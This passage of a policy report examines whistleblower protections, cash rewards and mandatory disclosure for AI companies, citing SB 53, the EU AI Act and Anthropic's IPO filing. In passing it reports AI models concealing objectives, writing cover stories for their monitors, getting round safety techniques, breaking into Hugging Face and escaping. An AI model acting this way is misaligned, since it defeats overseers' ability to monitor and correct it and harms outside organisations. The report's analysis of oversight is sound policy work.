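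### What carries over to AI

Reward programmes suit fraud cases unusually well because investigators can check a suspicious claim against invoices and bank records. If the company loses the case, it pays a penalty, and part of that money goes to the whistleblower. Some reports about AI fit this pattern better than others.

| What an employee reports | Can an official check it? | Is there a penalty to pay a reward from? |
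| --- | --- | --- |
| The company lied to investors about a failed safety test | Yes, from test records and filings | Yes, through the SEC |
| The company skipped a test it had promised in its safety plan | Yes, from test records | Possibly, but SB 53 offers no reward |
| A model has weak safeguards, but the company has broken no law | Yes, by repeating the test | No |
| AI will probably kill everyone within ten years | No | No |

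The False Claims Act might also apply if an AI company lied about safety tests to win a government contract. In the case of the researcher who found weak safeguards, an official with access to the model could check her claim by entering her prompts and seeing whether it helped with the attack, but there would be no penalty from which to pay her a reward. A government could pay her a fixed sum from public funds instead, but it would have to decide how dangerous a lawful product must be before someone who reports it gets paid. It would also risk paying people to report flaws that their own team was about to fix.

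Paying employees a share of the penalty also gives them a reason to wait, because a fraud usually grows with time and the penalty grows with it. The SEC discourages waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025. A report about a dangerous model is meant to prevent harm, so an AI programme would need to go further and pay the most for reports made before release, when there may be no damage from which to calculate a penalty.

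The rewards would also have to be larger. An expected reward of $140,000 is attractive to someone on an ordinary salary, but the researcher has $4 million of equity. If she earned $500,000 a year, an 8.6 per cent fall in income would cancel out the reward in a little over three years. Gitau and colleagues proposed a fine for retaliation of up to $46 million for Anthropic. If a law applied the same fine to companies that skipped a promised safety test, a reward of 10 to 30 per cent of the full amount would be worth between $4.6 million and $13.8 million. That might outweigh the risk to her shares, although it could also tempt people to exaggerate.

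Studies of fraud may in one respect understate how much AI insiders matter. Auditors, industry regulators and short sellers together exposed 38 per cent of the frauds that managers and directors had not revealed, but few people in such roles can examine an AI model before its release. Anthropic's stock exchange listing gives short sellers a reason to look for problems at the company, but they rely mainly on public information.

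The research on non-disclosure agreements applies more easily to speaking out, because a Glassdoor review, like a resignation post, can express an opinion without alleging anything illegal. But the state laws protect people who discuss unlawful conduct. To help an AI researcher, a similar law would also have to cover dangers that don't involve unlawful conduct, and it could still let the company keep her attack prompts confidential.

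### Four reforms compared

Each reform addresses a different fear. Workers in Movchan's survey cited blacklisting and losing equity about equally often, so a reform that addressed only one would leave many people silent.

| Reform | Fear it removes or reduces | Evidence that it brings out information | Fear that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on retaliation | Dismissal or demotion without a remedy | Weak: Dyck and colleagues found no increase after 2002 | Slow lawsuits, a stalled career, blacklisting that nobody can prove |
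| Limits on silencing clauses | A lawsuit or lost severance pay for criticising the company | Moderate: more negative reviews and news, but the laws also banned retaliation | Dismissal, and lawsuits over real secrets |
| Cash rewards | Ending up poorer | Strongest, but only for fraud: Dey and colleagues found 6.9 per cent more lawsuits | Years without income, and no reward if there is no penalty |
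| Protected equity | Losing shares already earned | No direct study | Losing shares that have not vested |

Cash rewards have the best evidence that they bring out information, but they suit the fewest AI dangers. They would work best for false statements to investors and broken safety commitments, where an official can check the facts and impose a penalty. They would not help an employee who wants to publish her estimate of the risk of extinction. Paying for such estimates would be a mistake because it would reward the most frightening ones.

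No study has tested whether protecting vested equity brings out more information, but the case for protecting it is strong. Most departing OpenAI employees signed the company's exit agreement when it threatened their shares. A rule that no company may cancel people's vested shares or exclude them from a tender offer because they criticized it would place almost no burden on an honest company. In May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises not to disparage it. Researchers could compare what those people said publicly before and after that date with what former employees of other AI companies said. The comparison would need care because a public scandal over the agreements happened in the same month.

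Limits on silencing clauses are the next most useful change for speaking out, and governments already know how to write them. A ban on retaliation looks weakest in the data, but the other reforms depend on it. Without one, a researcher who is free to criticise her company and sure to keep her vested shares can still lose her salary, her unvested equity and perhaps her visa the day after she speaks. The three states that Sockin and colleagues studied limited silencing clauses and strengthened protection from retaliation in the same laws, so the rise in complaints there is best read as evidence for combining the two measures.

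## What companies must disclose themselves

Even with strong protection and a possible reward, the researcher who found weak safeguards has to decide whether to risk her career. If a law made her company publish its misuse tests before each release, she would only have to write an accurate test report. Such a duty can cover dangers even when no other law is broken. It also doesn't depend on a brave person being on the right team, but its weakness is that the company writes the document.

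### When silence looks bad, and when it doesn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal what they know even when no law requires it. A seller with good news publishes it. Buyers then suspect that the silent sellers have worse news, so the silent sellers with the best news have a reason to publish too.

Suppose five AI companies have each run the same safety test. Investors who knew the results would value the companies at $90 billion, $70 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. A company may hide its result but can't lie about it. If all five stay silent, investors value each at the average, $50 billion, so the best two publish. The other three now average $30 billion, so the $50 billion company publishes. The last two average $20 billion, so the $30 billion company publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent,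 and investors can infer from this that it is worth $10 billion.

This stops working when investors can't tell whether a company has run the test, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each value, and only one of each pair has run the test. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and they are worth $50 billion on average. If the tested companies worth $30 billion and $10 billion also stay silent, investors can't distinguish them from the untested ones. The seven silent companies are worth $290 billion in total, so investors value each at about $41 billion. Silence therefore raises the $30 billion company's valuation by about $11 billion and the $10 billion company's by about $31 billion.

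AI developers are closer to the second case, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run on an unreleased model. A law can fix this by requiring a particular test, so that no company can claim not to know the result. An employee can have a similar effect by revealing that a test took place, even if she keeps the result confidential.

### Risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

US securities law makes companies disclose dangers that they might leave out of their advertising. A company selling shares to the public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The company is liable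 even if it made an honest mistake.

Anthropic warned in the S-1 it filed in October 2026 that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as Nolan reported. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

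Anthropic also wrote in its IPO filing that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The possible consequences included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy anyway. This is only weak evidence that warnings can cost a company money, because companies use risk factors to list possible losses and leave out the gains.

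Such passages also protect the company. An investor who loses money will find it harder to sue over a danger that Anthropic named in advance, so its lawyers have a reason to name as many as possible. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so length alone proves little. But in a section this long, readers can't easily tell which dangers worry the company's own researchers.

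Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quoted an example from page 28. Anthropic warned there that a flaw in today's models could spread into later ones, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models", and might be hard to detect. It then described the harm as damage to its own ability to deploy useful models. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI had predicted that it would describe dangers as harms to the company, because risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI companies should have to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else.

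Research on ordinary companies suggests that risk factors carry some information. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took account of what they wrote. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly when risk factors were specific. By that standard, Anthropic's most useful admission is that models have got round safety techniques, because it describes something that has already happened. The general warning of existential risk does not indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

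### Duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act

California and the EU require disclosures written about AI itself, but much of the material goes only to officials.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed every year; changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53 transparency report | All frontier developers | On releasing a new model | The public, with redactions |
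| SB 53 incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | State officials |
| EU safety framework and model report | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that follow the EU's code of practice | Framework within weeks of notifying the Commission about a model; report before release | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
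| EU serious incident report | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and manages their use inside the company. It must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in its transparency reports. SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

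Incident reports are short. A company gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

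*SB 53* also makes the summaries of internal use confidential, so Californians can't read about the stronger models a company keeps for itself, only about the ones it sells. These summaries are the documents most likely to cover the unreleased models that frightened the staff who spoke to Axios in November 2026.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. The fine would also be tiny compared with the $11 billion that a company in the earlier example gained by hiding a result. The company would have more reason to fear that investors would learn the result and stop believing its other claims.

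The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in during an internal test.

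New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier AI laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What companies have published, and enforcement so far

Some companies published unflattering results before the law required them to. In October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The report rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe on their own initiative as very low, "but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that two newer models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused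 for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

The Midas Project made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation the same month. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. In its published framework, it had promised extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group found no sign of these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it owed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could do this. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

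Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Under the law, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. But Hugging Face also knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret.

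In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another organisation's security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, raised the familiar objection about costs to smaller competitors but accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

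California then tried to find out what OpenAI had left out of its own account. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued it on 16 November, alleging that it had made deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

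No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but is not known to have used it by early December.

### What staff revealed that the documents did not

| Subject | What the company disclosed | What staff disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction | Anthropic named existential risk in its prospectus | Evan Hubinger put it above 10 per cent within ten years |
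| Models that deceive | Anthropic said its models had become better at concealing their objectives | Unnamed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that wrote cover stories for their monitors |
| Security before the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI described the attack afterwards | Two employees had warned executives months earlier |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | OpenAI acknowledged the equity clause after a reporter exposed it | Former staff supplied the documents |

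On the first two subjects, the companies and their staff broadly agreed, and staff mainly added numbers and detail. On the other two, staff revealed what executives had been told or had signed. Companies have the strongest reasons to leave out this kind of information, and are unlikely to volunteer that they ignored a warning. One advantage of the companies' statements is that Anthropic can be sued over its prospectus, whereas nobody can hold an anonymous source to account for exaggerating.

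Company disclosure also gives staff something to report. Suppose the researcher's company releases the model and publicly claims that its safeguards stopped every attempt to get help with a cyberattack, but her test results show that this is false. She now has evidence of a false statement rather than just a worry about a lawful product. She could take it to the SEC if the company repeated the claim to investors, or to the Attorney General if the claim concerned a catastrophic risk.

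In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because the company had published one. But outsiders couldn't determine whether the model could work independently for long periods. An employee who had seen the internal tests could tell the Attorney General whether the results supported OpenAI's answer.

Staff can also help officials ask more specific questions. A company can easily give a narrow answer to a subpoena for "all incidents", but would find that harder if the subpoena asked for the record of a particular test on a particular night. An employee could send an incident report to the Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public may. She would be safer sending the facts to the Attorney General, because SB 53's section on retaliation names the Attorney General but not the Office of Emergency Services.

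Public statements by staff may also make a company's own disclosures more candid. The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the risk of extinction in its prospectus, its alignment lead would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic later mentioned its staff's concerns. It might have done so anyway, since Amodei had often discussed the danger, but Hubinger's posts six weeks earlier made it riskier not to.

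### Whether disclosure duties make companies write less

Critics of required disclosure argue that a company will promise less if the law holds it to its promises, and that its staff will stop writing down bad news if officials may read it.

To comply with the new laws, Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Calvin is right, Anthropic kept its more ambitious statements in the voluntary policy, which is less likely to be enforced under SB 53.

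Anthropic also dropped a promise from the third version of its voluntary policy, which was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem", meaning that one careful developer can't make the world safe if others are careless. That explanation is unrelated to SB 53, so the change is poor evidence that the law made the company more cautious about what it wrote.

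The best evidence that staff record less comes from Google, where the pressure came from lawsuits rather than a disclosure law. Google trained employees to be careful about what they put in writing, and its internal chats deleted themselves by default. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. An AI company could do the same with safety tests. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but those won't include a bad result that nobody wrote down.

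Evidence from drinking water, however, suggests that mandatory disclosure can change suppliers' behaviour. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to customers each year. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that larger suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail the reports to customers, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent as a result. But water suppliers can't avoid bad news by not looking for it, because they must test for listed contaminants by methods that regulators set, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests.

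The objection is therefore strongest against laws like SB 53, which bind a company to a plan it writes itself, and weaker against laws that specify which tests a company must run and which records it must keep. California may be moving in that direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors working inside AI companies and broader incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). His office announced next steps on mandatory standards on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). No California law currently requires AI developers to be audited. An auditor who watched the researcher run her test would know that the safeguards had failed, even if her manager told her to leave the result out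 of the report.
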